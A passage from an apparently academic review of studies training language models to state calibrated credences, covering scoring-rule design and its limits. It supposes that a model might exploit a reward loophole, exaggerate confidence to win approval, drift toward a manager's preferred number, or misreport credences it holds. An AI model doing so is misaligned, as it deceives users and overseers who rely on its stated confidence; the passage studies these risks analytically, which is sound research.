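If the model reports its credence p honestly, the expected reward for a claim is 0.4 + p². Even a claim that is certainly false earns 0.4 if the model gives it a credence of 0, so the charge no longer discourages any claim. The model didn't exploit this by adding obvious falsehoods, as its accuracy rose to 83.9 per cent. But anyone who combines the two ideas should leave out the added 1. With a charge of k, the expected reward is then p² − k, so a claim is worth making only if p is above √k. A charge of 0.36 sets the threshold at 0.6.

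Liu and Wang got better results by training the credences separately. They had a larger model correct the credences in an answer without changing its claims, then trained the original model to prefer the corrected version. The model could therefore learn only from the differences in the credences and the reasons for them. ConfTuner has the same advantage because it compares every possible credence for a single answer.

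In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable steps. Llama-3.1-8B's average on a combined measure of accuracy and detail rose from 61.5 to 71.8 across five tests. The method lets a model consider a doubtful claim without committing to it, but it uses no scoring rule, and the final answer gives the reader no credence to score.

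### What a single speaker cannot show

None of these studies tests the full arrangement, in which several participants state credences, challenge one another and keep a commitment store. In each, one model answers a prompt and the exchange ends. Robinson and colleagues' debates between models and people had commitment stores but no credences. Zhou and colleagues rewarded several agents for their credences, but those credences were about whether the agents' own contributions were relevant.

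The single-speaker results can't show how a model behaves when it benefits from being believed, because Damani and colleagues' model got no extra reward if a reader trusted a stated confidence of 0.9. An agent also trained to win users' approval or get its plans accepted would have a reason to exaggerate its confidence despite the Brier term.

They also can't show how a model responds when someone challenges its credence. When the manager asks "Why 0.8?", a good reply might defend the figure or lower it in response to new evidence, but a model might instead move towards whatever number the manager seems to prefer. It could do this and still have a low calibration error on HotpotQA, where it states each credence once and nobody replies. The experiments also don't include another speaker whose credence the model could copy, or an opponent who decides which of its statements need a number.

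Calibration is only indirect evidence of honesty, because we can't directly observe a model's credences. When Damani and colleagues trained a model only for correctness, they found a sign that its answers contained more information than its stated credences. They trained a second model to read the first model's reasoning and answers and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The second model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, compared with 0.37 for the first model's stated credences. But the second model had learned from answers marked right or wrong, so this doesn't prove that the first model held better credences and misreported them.

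These models changed because training on thousands of scored examples adjusted their parameters. A manager who tells a trained model that its credences will be scored is only giving it an instruction. Zhang and colleagues' audit experiments suggest that describing the scoring may have less effect than listing the payoffs.
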